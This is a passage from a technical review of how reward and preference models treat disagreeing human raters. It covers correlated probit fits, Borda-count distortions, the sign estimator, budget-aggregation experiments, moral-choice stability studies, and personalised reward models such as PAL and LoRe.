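share ranking a, b, c in that order = share preferring b to c − share picking b from all three.

This holds because everyone who prefers b to c either likes b best or ranks a first, b second and c third. So combining pairwise and three-way choices gives the proportion of every ranking of three options, even when their boundaries cross.

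*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to fit a correlated probit model. In this model, each option's value varies from one response to the next, and the person picks the option with the highest value in the set shown. The values follow a joint normal distribution with an unknown mean for each option and an unknown covariance matrix. As we saw earlier, different covariance matrices can give the same choice probabilities for every set of options, so the paper uses a convention to select one of them. Even then, when there are at least three options, infinitely many models fit the same pairwise choices.

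This is partly because pairwise choices provide too few rates to determine all the unknowns. With n options, the model has n − 1 free means and n(n − 1)/2 free entries in the covariance matrix, less one for the overall scale. Pairwise choices provide only n(n − 1)/2 rates, n − 2 too few. The problem is worst when all the means are equal, because every pair then splits evenly whatever the covariances are. For example, let A and B be two cautious answers and C a blunt one, all with mean 0 and variance 1.

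| Correlation between A and B (C unrelated to both) | Each pair | C chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 43% |

When A and B appeal to the same people, they split those people's choices, so C wins more often. The logit, the many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model, predicts one third in both rows.

The proof that three-way choices are enough begins with three options. Only differences between their values matter, so we can draw each possible response as a point in a plane. Three lines, one for each pair, divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. We then stretch the plane until the normal distribution becomes circular. The rate for each pair gives the distance from the centre of the distribution to that pair's line, and the proportion of responses in the region between two lines gives the angle between them. We know the lines' directions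 before stretching, so we can use the angles to work out how much the plane was stretched, which gives the covariances up to scale. For more options, we repeat this for every set of three. Sets that share a pair must give the same variance for that pair's difference, which puts all the sets on one scale.

The number of three-way rankings needed grows as n²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error in each mean and covariance. For 100 options and an error of 0.1, that is a million rankings before constants. No fixed plan of questions can improve on this rate, because every pair has to appear about 1/ε² times. However, the bound also contains a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Since three options have six possible rankings, γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 10¹⁸. The result therefore shows how the number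 of rankings needed depends on n and ε, but it doesn't give a usable sample size.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the model by giving it one person's ranking of four items and having it predict which of two others the person would prefer. On simulated data with equal means and random covariances, a probit model trained on pairs was right 51 per cent of the time, and one trained on three-way choices was right 67 per cent of the time. The improvement on real data was smaller. On the sushi dataset in which everyone ranked every item, the pairwise probit scored 65 per cent, the logit 66 per cent and the three-way probit 68 per cent. On jokes and films, the three-way probit beat the pairwise one but was about level with the logit, which does not model correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average preferences in these datasets.

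Correlations made more difference when the models were used to choose a menu of two kinds of sushi that would please as many people as possible. The logit chose tuna and fatty tuna. The three-way model chose tuna and sea urchin, which some people love and others dislike, and more people found their favourite on that menu.

Three-way choices still don't distinguish one inconsistent rater from many raters with different ideals. A rater whose ideal shifts between choices and a population of raters with fixed ideals will choose each of the three answers at the same rate if their ideals have the same spread, because each response depends on a single draw of the ideal. Three-way choices can show that a taste for A goes with a taste for B, but a developer needs repeated labels from the same raters to know whether those tastes belong to particular people.

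### What a single score represents when raters differ

Developers often ignore these distinctions and fit one Bradley–Terry score per answer to everyone's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what this score represents when choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the fitted model. Examples include the rater's identity, their mood and the instructions they received.

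They prove that the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other options. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. At the best fit, the score sₐ of each option a satisfies

Σ F(sₐ − s_b) + λsₐ = Σ P(a over b),

where the sums run over all options b (counting a against itself as one half), F is the logistic function, and λ is positive and comes from a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. The left side is the same increasing function of sₐ for every option. An option with a higher total on the right must therefore have a higher score.

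This can give a strange ranking even in the simplest ideal-point model. Suppose the answers are at 10, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, and the ideals have mean 6 and standard deviation 2.

| Answer | Average squared distance from the ideal | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 29 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 40 | 0.16 |

The answer at 10 is closer to the ideal on average and beats the answer at 1 in 60 per cent of choices. But the fitted model ranks the answer at 1 higher, and predicts that the answer at 10 will win only 46 per cent of the time. The answer at 1 scores high because it almost always beats the answer at 0. If the developer removes the answer at 0 from the comparisons, the model ranks the answer at 10 above the answer at 1. This happens whether the ideals belong to one rater whose ideal varies or to many raters with different fixed ideals, because the choice probabilities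 are the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores follow average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option. Comparison noise meets this condition when the ideal is fixed, but variation in ideals does not. A rater who wants more caution than average values all the cautious answers more highly, and the effect is larger for answers farther from the mean.

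A different failure occurs when a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. The paper gives the example of a chatbot for students applying to college, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income students slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, while the low-income minority benefits greatly from the information. The chatbot learns from the majority's choices to leave it out. More generally, the paper proves that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pairwise choices alone, since a choice doesn't show how strongly the person feels.

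A partial remedy is to fit a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single number. This method was tested on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the training data didn't include which criterion applied to each pair. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The drop correctly indicates that the data lack information that affected the raters' choices, in this case the criterion they used.

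A wide spread of scores can also serve as a warning. The researchers took prompts that trick chatbots into harmful answers and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did this for 25 per cent of the prompts. Another version of the new method did it for 32 per cent, but penalising answers with widely spread scores reduced this to 13 per cent. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model. A developer can't use a wide spread to decide whether to personalise, because it could mean either that raters disagree with each other or that individual raters are inconsistent.

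### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain that a single score is distorted because the usual fit gives confident raters less influence than hesitant ones. Suppose each rater's utility is a weighted sum of features and the differences between options follow a normal distribution. The usual fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices, P(1 − P), where P is the probability that they choose a given option from a pair. This variance is 0.25 on a pair where the rater is undecided and about 0.05 on one where the rater is 95 per cent sure.

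The proposed alternative, the sign estimator, changes only the rule for judging fit. It picks the scores that most often rank the chosen option higher, rather than those that best match the choice probabilities. This works if raters' departures from the average utility are symmetric, meaning that for every rater who departs in one direction, another departs equally far in the other. The majority then always favours the option with the higher average utility. Normally distributed ideals meet this condition for every pair of answers. In the last example, the majority prefers 10 to 1 and 1 to 0, so the sign estimator recovers the correct order.

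The sign estimator doesn't help when the minority feels more strongly, although the paper uses such a case to show what is wrong with the usual fit. Suppose 70 per cent of users value an option at 1, the rest value it at −3, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The option's average utility is −0.2, so the alternative is better on average. With logistic noise, users still choose the option 53 per cent of the time, so the usual fit ranks it first. The sign estimator does too, because the preferences aren't symmetric. It would fail in the same way on the Pell Grant example.

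The estimator's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of choices, so halving the error takes eight times as many choices instead of the usual four. Aouad and colleagues point out that the best earlier methods for equally general populations become much slower as the number of features grows. Finding the exact best fit is computationally hard, so they use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training.

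To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 people based on their answers to a long survey. The model gave each simulated person's probability of preferring one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each person and treated the average as the true one. The angle between the usual fit and this average was 63 degrees, and the sign estimator reduced it to 41 degrees. It also reduced the share of pairs that the fitted scores ranked differently from the true average, from 12 or 13 per cent to 8 per cent. The method assumes symmetric preferences, but the simulated ones had not been made symmetric, so it tolerated some violation of this assumption.

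The researchers also tried an expectation-maximisation algorithm that used the simulated people's identities to sort them into groups. With two groups, it did better than the usual fit but worse than the sign estimator, and its results worsened with three or five groups. The simulated people differed only moderately, as a typical pair gave probabilities about 10 percentage points apart. When the researchers exaggerated these differences, the sign estimator's advantage over the usual fit grew.

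## Do people choose the option nearer their ideal?

Most choice data can't directly test the nearest-option rule, because the analyst infers the ideal from the same choices that the rule is supposed to explain. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2026), in *What Are People's Actual Utility Functions in Budget Aggregation?*, avoided this by first asking participants for their ideal division of a public budget of 100 among three to five issues, such as health, education and defence. Participants then saw pairs of budgets, neither matching their ideal, and chose one from each pair. In the main polls, the researchers built each pair so that two rival rules ranked the two budgets in opposite orders.

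Participants from an internet panel in one country gave 5,162 sets of answers across 67 polls. Each poll contained two questions in which one option was the participant's own ideal. The researchers dropped everyone who didn't choose it, assuming they weren't paying attention, and kept 3,239 sets of answers. This screening probably removed many careless participants, but it also removed anyone whose stated ideal wasn't really their favourite.

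### Five rules for comparing budgets

Suppose a participant's ideal gives 50, 30 and 20 to three issues. The ℓ1 rule adds the absolute differences from the ideal, so the budget (41, 30, 29) is at a distance of 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. The ℓ2 rule squares the differences before adding them, which makes it the nearest-option rule with equal weights. The Leontief rule uses only the issue that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount. In (41, 30, 29) that is the first issue, with 41/50 = 0.82.

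| Budget | ℓ1 distance | Squared distance | Leontief score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | 18 | 162 | 0.82 |
| 43, 40, 17 | 20 | 158 | 0.85 |
| 43, 26, 31 | 22 | 186 | 0.86 |

Lower distances and higher Leontief scores are better, so the first budget is best by ℓ1 distance, the second by squared distance and the third by Leontief score.

The study also tested two rules from statistics. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the ratios between the actual and ideal amounts, so it treats a cut from 20 to 10 as worse than a cut from 50 to 40. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the actual and ideal budgets, with each treated as an arrow from the origin. Both rules favor the second budget here.

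### Which rule fits best

In their main comparison, Amster and colleagues used budgets with four issues and tested every pairing of the five rules. The 708 participants made ten choices each, and only 41.8 per cent agreed with one of the two competing rules every time. Guessing would produce such agreement 0.2 per cent of the time, so the rules do predict choices better than chance. But allowing one exception raises the figure only to about 53 per cent. Instead excusing choices where the rule scored the two budgets within 15 per cent of each other raises it to about 45 per cent.

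Adding up the study's counts for each rule gives the following.

| Rule | Participants in polls testing the rule | Followed it in all ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 323 | 34% |
| Squared distance | 250 | 26% |
| KL divergence | 254 | 25% |
| ℓ1 | 334 | 11% |
| Leontief | 255 | 8% |

The paper identifies cosine similarity and KL divergence as the best rules, although squared distance does as well as KL on this measure. Squared distance did worse than both in direct comparisons. Thirteen participants consistently followed KL and one followed squared distance, while 25 followed cosine similarity and 14 followed squared distance. Squared distance beat ℓ1 by 22 to 2 and Leontief by 28 to 6. These results understate how well each rule would predict ordinary choices, because the study deliberately used pairs on which the rules disagreed.

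Ideal-point models can partly accommodate the success of KL over squared distance, because KL divergence is approximately a weighted squared distance near the ideal. For a budget q close to the ideal p, it is approximately half the sum of (q − p)²/p over the issues. Each issue has a weight of 1/p, so missing an ideal of 20 by ten points counts two and a half times as much as missing an ideal of 50 by ten points. An analyst could represent these weights with a metric, but they depend on the ideal. Participants with different ideals would therefore have different metrics, and pooling their choices to learn a single metric would be a mistake.

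The best metric may also depend on the topic. In polls with three issues, most of the consistent participants chose in line with KL rather than squared distance when dividing a national budget, but the reverse was true for a municipal budget.

### Symmetry around the stated ideal

Some failures of the ideal-point model remain even when the weights are learned. Under any metric, two budgets that differ from the ideal by the same amounts in opposite directions are equally far from it. Amster and colleagues tested whether people's choices reflect this symmetry by asking participants to compare two budgets, then reversing both budgets' deviations from the ideal and asking again. Of 61 participants, 17 (28 per cent) gave matching answers in at least five of six such tests. The expected share is 11 per cent if people guess and about 70 per cent if they follow a metric 90 per cent of the time.

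The result is even clearer in a smaller poll limited to people who wanted to give the same amount to two issues, for example with an ideal of (40, 30, 30). Such a person might compare (40, 15, 45) with (40, 45, 15). Any metric centred on the stated ideal puts these two options at the same distance from it, yet 13 of the 31 participants favoured the same issue in all ten of their pairs.

People may mind a cut to one issue more than a cut to another, and increases may not compensate equally. The analyst would then need a distance that increases faster in some directions than in others. The stated ideal may also be slightly wrong. The polls asked for multiples of 5, and (40, 30, 30) was the most common ideal for three issues. If someone who stated that ideal actually chooses according to (40, 28, 32), their squared distance is 338 from (40, 15, 45) and 578 from (40, 45, 15), so they would favour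 the third issue every time.

An ideal-point model could explain this person's choices with a fitted ideal of (40, 28, 32). The failure of symmetry is therefore evidence against treating people's stated ideals as exact, and only partly against the nearest-option rule. As with the rater who overvalues warnings, the choices alone wouldn't show whether the stated or the fitted ideal is the person's real standard.

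### When one option is clearly nearer

People choose the option nearer their ideal much more often when every reasonable distance measure agrees on which one is nearer. In one poll, each pair included a budget that was at least as close to the participant's ideal as the other on every issue, closer on at least one, and never on the opposite side of the ideal from the other. Of 87 participants, 66 chose the closer budget in all ten pairs, and about 94 per cent of all choices were for the closer budget. This is good evidence that preference peaks near the stated ideal, whatever the shape of the decline around it.

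In a similar poll, Amster and colleagues took a random budget and moved it some fraction of the way towards the participant's ideal. Participants chose the moved budget 77 per cent of the time when it had moved a tenth of the way, and between 85 and 93 per cent of the time for larger moves, with no clear trend. If the errors came from a wandering ideal, they would be rarest for the smallest move, because the boundary between the two budgets is then farthest from the ideal. The errors look more like occasional lapses, plus some difficulty telling very similar budgets apart.

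Another poll offers evidence on whether people compare distances or squared distances. Participants chose between two plans for a two-year budget. In one plan, one year matched the participant's ideal and the other missed it by, say, (−20, 10, 10). In the other plan, the two years missed it by (−10, 10, 0) and (−10, 0, 10). The first plan is better if dissatisfaction is the sum of the yearly distances from the ideal (24.5 against 28.3), but the second is better if it is the sum of the squared distances (400 against 600). Only 17 of 88 participants chose as plain distance predicts. Among the half of participants with the most consistent answers, 73 per cent of choices favoured spreading the deviation over both years.

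This supports squaring the distance, at least for national budgets. For municipal budgets, the choices split about evenly. The argument also depends on people valuing the two years equally, but in a preliminary poll, 24 of 39 participants always preferred to have their ideal budget in the first year.

### Painkillers and the fit of a consumer map

Older consumer studies usually lacked a stated ideal and judged the model by how well it fitted the data. To illustrate their method, DeSarbo and colleagues asked seven administrative staff at the University of Pennsylvania to compare all 28 pairs of eight painkiller brands. They saw photographs of the packages, with prices and ingredients. The model calculated each brand's position from its price and how much aspirin, acetaminophen, buffering agents and caffeine it contained, and estimated an ideal point for each person.

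| Dimensions | Parameters | Choices fitted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 73% |
| 2 | 23 | 85% |
| 3 | 33 | 87% |

DeSarbo and colleagues preferred two dimensions because a third produced no significant improvement. The first dimension mostly separated aspirin from acetaminophen, and the second mostly reflected price and buffering. Some of the results matched what people had said beforehand. For example, a man allergic to aspirin had an ideal near the two aspirin-free brands.

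The 85 per cent fit was measured on the same 196 choices used to estimate the model's parameters, so it is weaker evidence than a similar fit to new choices would be. The comparison also covered only versions of the model with different numbers of dimensions. It didn't include a model in which preference simply rises or falls with each feature, so it can't show that people had an ideal level of any feature.

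The raw choices give further reason for caution. The model had a fit of 93 per cent for four people, but a plain ranking of the brands would have fitted their choices perfectly, because none of the four had contradicted themselves. The brand nearest the fitted ideal was the person's most frequent choice for only two of the seven people. One woman chose Bufferin over every other brand and said that plain aspirin upset her stomach, but the model placed her closest to Bayer, which is plain aspirin.

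### How standard learners handle an ideal point

If people choose by an ideal point, an analyst who fits a different model may not notice. In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated people who followed one of five choice rules, including an ideal-point rule, and tested how well four standard models predicted their choices. The models were a linear logit, an additive model that fits a separate curve to each attribute, a neural network, and a Gaussian process, which makes few assumptions about the shape of preferences.

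All the learners had difficulty with the ideal-point rule. With four attributes and 10 to 100 training choices, the Gaussian process did best, with an average score of 2,056 on a measure where lower is better. By the study's formula, predicting 50 per cent for each of the 1,500 test choices would score about 2,109, so the best learner was only slightly better than guessing. For a rule in which utility rises linearly with each attribute, the best score was 1,138.

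Less noise in the choices didn't help the logit or the neural network learn the ideal-point rule, but the additive model's score improved by 7 per cent and the Gaussian process's by 5 per cent. Cao and colleagues attribute the general lack of improvement to the attribute values they used.

The logit did poorly because the simulation drew attribute values evenly from a range and put the ideal at the median, which is the worst case for a linear score. On the caution scale, this is like having answers spread evenly from 0 to 10 and an ideal of 5. An answer at 8 is as good as one at 2, so more cautious answers win as often as less cautious ones, and the best linear score is flat. With an ideal of 9, a linear score would do quite well. Adding the square of each attribute would have let the logit represent the rule exactly.

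If the weights are positive, the printed formula also gives higher utility to the option farther from the ideal. This doesn't affect the comparison much, because the rule is just as hard to learn when every choice is reversed.

The same learners performed differently on real data from 822 people, who each made 16 choices between energy policies. After training on ten of a person's choices, the logit and the neural network most often predicted five or six of the remaining six correctly, while the Gaussian process most often predicted four or five. One likely reason is that people generally want lower bills and less pollution, so few of these preferences have a peak in the middle. Ten choices are also too few for a flexible learner to find a peak if there is one.

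### Repeated choices between kidney patients

All these models assume that a person has an ideal, or a distribution of ideals, that lasts long enough to measure. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's moral choices are this stable. They asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 questions each over two weeks. Six pairs of patients reappeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

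When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, 12 to 14 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual answer, compared with 10 per cent on the one pair that proved controversial in the first study. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

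These percentages measure departures from a person's usual choice, so they are lower than the rate at which two of that person's answers disagree. The spread that Boerstler and colleagues report implies that two answers by the same person to a controversial pair in the second study would differ about one time in five. Two different people would disagree 40 to 50 per cent of the time. If each person had a wandering ideal, then by the formula for repeat rates in the previous section, roughly 80 per cent of the variation would come from lasting differences between people.

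Most of the changes also occurred where a noisy but stable rater would make them. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score the patients. People were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart. On the controversial pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6), so the changes don't seem to come from rushing.

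The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and compared its predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule | 88% | 89% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |

The simulated person never changed the rule or made a mistake, so the disagreement of 11 or 12 per cent comes from fitting a model to so few choices. Models fitted to real people's choices disagreed more, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change their decision process between sessions. But a person with a fixed standard and ordinary noise in their choices would also produce more disagreement than the simulated person. A fairer baseline would include errors at the rate seen in the repeated pairs.

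The small gap between the first and last rows is also misleading, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so had less random error than the models of single sessions.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether people choose the option nearer their ideal, because most of the features, such as the years of life a patient would gain, have no obvious ideal level in the middle. Its results suggest that many people have a lasting standard for such choices, but also that an analyst who asks each question once will sometimes record the opposite of a person's usual answer.

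### Views that form during the task

Repeated choices can't show what people were thinking. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who compared kidney patients and explained their reasons during the interviews. Ten used thresholds or otherwise let a feature's importance depend on its level. Some ignored certain features to simplify the decision, and some gave each patient points.

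A threshold requires a small change to the model. Suppose a rater wants caution of at least 5 and doesn't care how far above 5 an answer is. This rater has an acceptable range instead of an ideal point, so answers at 6 and 9 are equally good. An analyst could set the distance to zero throughout the range. Fitting an ordinary ideal-point model would produce a single number with no special importance to the rater.

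A rater who ignores some features is harder to model if the ignored features change from pair to pair. The distance metric would then change too, so no fixed set of weights would describe the rater. The rater might still follow a stable procedure, but it would not compare distances from an ideal.

Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion they had already expressed, which Keswani and colleagues describe as learning during the task. Six were unsure of some decisions, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Explaining each decision to an interviewer may encourage people to reconsider, so fewer raters might change their opinions if they only clicked on an answer. But if someone works out what they think while answering, their early choices weren't based on a complete standard.

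A lasting change in the rater's ideal is a more serious problem than an unequal weight or an asymmetric distance, and a good average fit can hide it. Suppose a rater makes 100 choices with an ideal of 6, then another 100 with an ideal of 8. A model in which the ideal varies randomly around a fixed mean would put that mean near 7, which was never the rater's ideal, and would treat the change as noise. Comparing the odd-numbered choices with the even-numbered ones wouldn't reveal the change, because both halves would give an ideal near 7. Fitting the first 100 choices and the last 100 separately would reveal it, provided that both sets included pairs with midpoints between 6 and 8.

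## How are ideal-point models used to train reward models from human labels?

Developers usually pool all raters' labels and fit one Bradley–Terry score to them. A neural network takes a prompt and an answer and outputs the score, and training adjusts the network so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one the rater chose as well as possible.

A reward model with a single score for all raters treats the difference between a rater who wants a caution level of 3 and one who wants 8 as noise. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each rater an ideal point and learns the space in which to measure distances from it.

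### How PAL builds a reward model

PAL uses a foundation model, a large network already trained on text or images, to turn a prompt and an answer into an embedding. Distances between raw embeddings may not match what raters care about, so PAL passes each embedding through a further network, f, which all raters share, and measures distances between the outputs. If f is linear, with f(x) = Ax, the squared distance from w to x is (x − w)ᵀAᵀA(x − w), and learning f means learning the shared metric M = AᵀA. A nonlinear f can also bend the space.

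The raters' ideals are not free either. PAL learns K prototype ideals p₁, …, p_K, and each rater's ideal is a weighted average of them:

w = π₁p₁ + … + π_K p_K,

where the weights π are the rater's own, are never negative and add up to 1. On the caution scale, with prototypes at 3 and 8, the rater with an ideal of 6 has weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

There are two versions. Version A scores an answer by −‖f(x) − f(w)‖², where x combines the prompt and the answer, so the rater has the same ideal for every prompt. In version B, each prototype is a function of the prompt, and the rater's ideal z is the weighted average of these functions' outputs. This suits someone who wants caution in medical answers and bluntness about grammar. Version B scores an answer by the inner product of f(answer) and z, up to a sign that the learned functions can absorb. Because every f(answer) is scaled to length 1, this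 still ranks answers by their distance from an ideal point, as noted earlier for options on a sphere. Chen and colleagues found version B the more reliable default.

To train on a label, the computer works out the rater's ideal from their current weights, scores both answers and calculates a loss, typically

−log F(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer),

with F the logistic function. It then adjusts f, the prototypes and that rater's weights to reduce the loss. Everyone's labels shape f and the prototypes, but only a rater's own labels change their weights.

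For a new rater, the computer keeps f and the prototypes fixed and learns only the K weights. In the caution example, this is a single unknown number. If the new rater picks 7 over 4, their ideal is probably above 5.5, so the weight on the prototype at 8 is probably more than one half. But if a new rater's ideal is 9, PAL can't place them above 8 however many labels they give, because 9 is outside the range of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future versions keep learning prototypes as new people arrive.

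For version A with a linear f, they also prove that the number of labels needed from each rater grows with K, provided there are enough raters to determine the shared parts. Canal and colleagues' earlier bound grew with the length of the embedding. The new result also holds for new raters. The proof assumes answers drawn from a sphere, where choices can't determine the position of an ideal, so it guarantees good predictions but not the recovery of anyone's standard.

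### Tests on summaries, images and personas

The main test used summaries of Reddit posts. Ten raters supplied about 21,000 training labels, roughly 2,100 each, and 31 other people served as new raters. The test compared PAL with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the choices without a separate reward model, and with a personalised version of DPO. PAL used two prototypes and ten labels from each new rater.

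| Model | Parameters | Familiar raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, version B, large | 352 million | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| PAL, version A, large | 352 million | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL, version B, small | 2.4 million | 79.5% | 74.9% |
| PAL, version A, small | 1.6 million | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Personalised DPO, five clusters | 6.7 billion | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.7 billion | 58.9% | 55.4% |

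The small versions leave the foundation model unchanged, and their parameter counts include only the parameters added to it. Their accuracy depends heavily on the foundation model's embeddings. Replacing OPT-350M with DistilBERT raised the accuracy of small version A from 53 to 73 per cent for familiar raters. The large version B outperformed personalised DPO with about 19 times fewer parameters, not the 100 times fewer claimed in the paper's abstract.

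These results are weak evidence about human disagreement, because the researchers replaced the raters' real choices so that some raters always preferred the longer summary and the others always preferred the shorter one. A program that counted words and knew which group a rater belonged to would be right every time. The large version B scored 60 per cent with a single prototype, so nearly all of its success comes from adding a second one, and the data contain exactly two opposite types of rater.

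The gap is large for new raters because personalised DPO treats each of them as an average person, while PAL learned from ten of their labels. About 70 per cent of the new raters had been assigned to prefer longer summaries, so always predicting the longer one would have scored about 70 per cent if each rater counted equally, well above both DPO models. Even with 100 labels from each new rater, the large version A reached only 74 per cent.

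On real choices between generated images, PAL used only one prototype, so it was not personalised. The dataset, Pick-a-Pic, contains hardly any disagreement. In its training data, different people judged the same pair in 12,487 cases and disagreed in 701. Chen and colleagues point out that the raters followed a rubric, so their choices reflect its criteria more than their own preferences. On test pairs that had not leaked into the training data, PAL scored 70.0 per cent and PickScore, the best earlier model, scored 68.0 per cent. PAL has 6.3 million trained parameters, compared with PickScore's 986 million, but it still needs an image model of about PickScore's size to compute the embeddings.

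The researchers then created disagreement by tinting some of the images and having half the users prefer blue tints and the other half red. With the largest share of tinted pairs, PAL predicted 95 per cent of choices, while a single-score model predicted 75 per cent. In another test, simulated users each had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and agreed with statements that matched it. With 10,000 users per interest and 1,000 labels from each user, accuracy approached 100 per cent once PAL had as many prototypes as there were interests.

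In PAL's own experiments, using more than one prototype helped only when the researchers had built disagreement into the data. The image result on real labels is evidence for a more efficient way to train a single score.

### What the ideal point adds

On a fixed caution scale, the ideal-point rule excludes most rankings. A learned map removes this restriction. Take any score s(x) that never exceeds some number c, define f(x) = √(c − s(x)), and put the ideal at 0. Then

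−(f(x) − 0)² = s(x) − c,

and c cancels from every comparison. Suppose a rater likes caution 2 and caution 8 equally and dislikes everything between. No ideal on the caution scale describes this rater, but a map that sends both 2 and 8 to zero does. For one rater, then, an ideal point with an unrestricted map predicts nothing that a Bradley–Terry score could not. Real networks can't represent every map, but that limits an ordinary reward model of the same size too.

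Several raters don't change this if the space has enough dimensions. Suppose N raters have any bounded scores s₁, …, s_N. Let the first N coordinates of f(x) be s₁(x)/2, …, s_N(x)/2, and choose one further coordinate so that f(x) always has the same length, R. Put rater i's ideal at distance 1 along axis i. Then

−‖f(x) − wᵢ‖² = sᵢ(x) − R² − 1,

which gives every rater exactly the score we started with.

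The model therefore meaningfully restricts what raters can prefer only when the number of dimensions or prototypes is well below the number of raters. In version B with two prototypes, a rater's preference for one answer over another is a weighted average of the two prototypes' preferences. If both prototypes favour the first answer, the model predicts that every rater will too. A few labels can be enough for a new rater because the model only has to estimate where that rater stands between the prototypes. But if a rater isn't between them, the model will make wrong predictions that more of that rater's own labels can't correct.

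The fitted ideal has no meaning by itself because, as we saw earlier, an unknown map can be shifted, rotated and stretched without changing any choice. A learned map can also be bent. The prototypes aren't unique either. If all raters have ideals between 3 and 8, prototypes at 2 and 9 fit as well as prototypes at 3 and 8, but the weight on the upper prototype for a rater with an ideal of 6 changes from 0.6 to 0.57. A prototype need not correspond to any type of person. To report that a rater's standard is caution 6, a developer has to anchor the space, for example by keeping a measured caution score as one fixed coordinate.

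### Low-rank reward models on the same data

If the benefit comes from shared structure, a simpler model with the same structure should do as well. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) drops the ideal point and learns B basic scores that all raters share. Each rater's score is a weighted average of these, so a new rater needs only B weights. The paper shows that PAL's version B is a special case of this model. Conversely, if the scores are bounded and the map is unrestricted, we can turn any LoRe model into an ideal-point model with one extra dimension by using the B basic scores in the construction above and placing each rater's ideal point at their B weights.

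Bose and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets, using the same embeddings. The first dataset has simulated users. The second has real people's choices between Reddit summaries, and the third, PRISM, has conversations in which participants from 75 countries chose between chatbot answers. The table gives accuracy for new raters.

| Data | Labels per new rater | One Bradley–Terry score | PAL | LoRe |
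|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit, 100 labels per familiar rater | 50 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, 150 labels per familiar rater | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

On Reddit summaries with real labels, PAL beat a single score by about 5 points in one setting and did no better in the other. On the relabelled summaries, adding a second prototype had improved the result by more than 30 points. On PRISM, PAL did better than a single score for raters seen in training (71 against 64 per cent) but slightly worse for new raters.

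LoRe came first in every test, though its developers ran the comparison. The tests with simulated users also favour LoRe, because each user's score is a weighted average of ten existing reward models' scores, the form LoRe assumes. The PRISM result is the most surprising, because LoRe's basic scores were linear in the embeddings here. An average of them is therefore also a single linear score, like the Bradley–Terry baseline. Unless one model was better trained than the other, the ten-point gain must come from about four labels per person.

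With so few labels, the starting weights matter. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted average of basic scores but trains the starting weights. For each training rater, the method adjusts the weights on a few labels and tests them on that rater's other labels. It then changes the shared starting weights and basic scores so that the same few adjustments would have worked better. Raters who are hard to fit count for more, so that the majority doesn't decide the starting weights alone.

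*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests a modified version of PAL, so its results don't measure how well PAL performs as published. The modified version replaces each rater's own weights with a shared network that predicts them, so that it can handle raters who were not in its training data.

All these methods need to know which labels came from the same person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't. It learns a collection of reward functions such that, if 69 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another, about 69 per cent of the functions score that answer higher. Such a collection can represent a divided population, but a developer can't tell from it which function suits which person. As with any anonymous labels, the collection would also look the same if every rater's ideal varied in the same way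 from one choice to the next.

### Learning while the user is present

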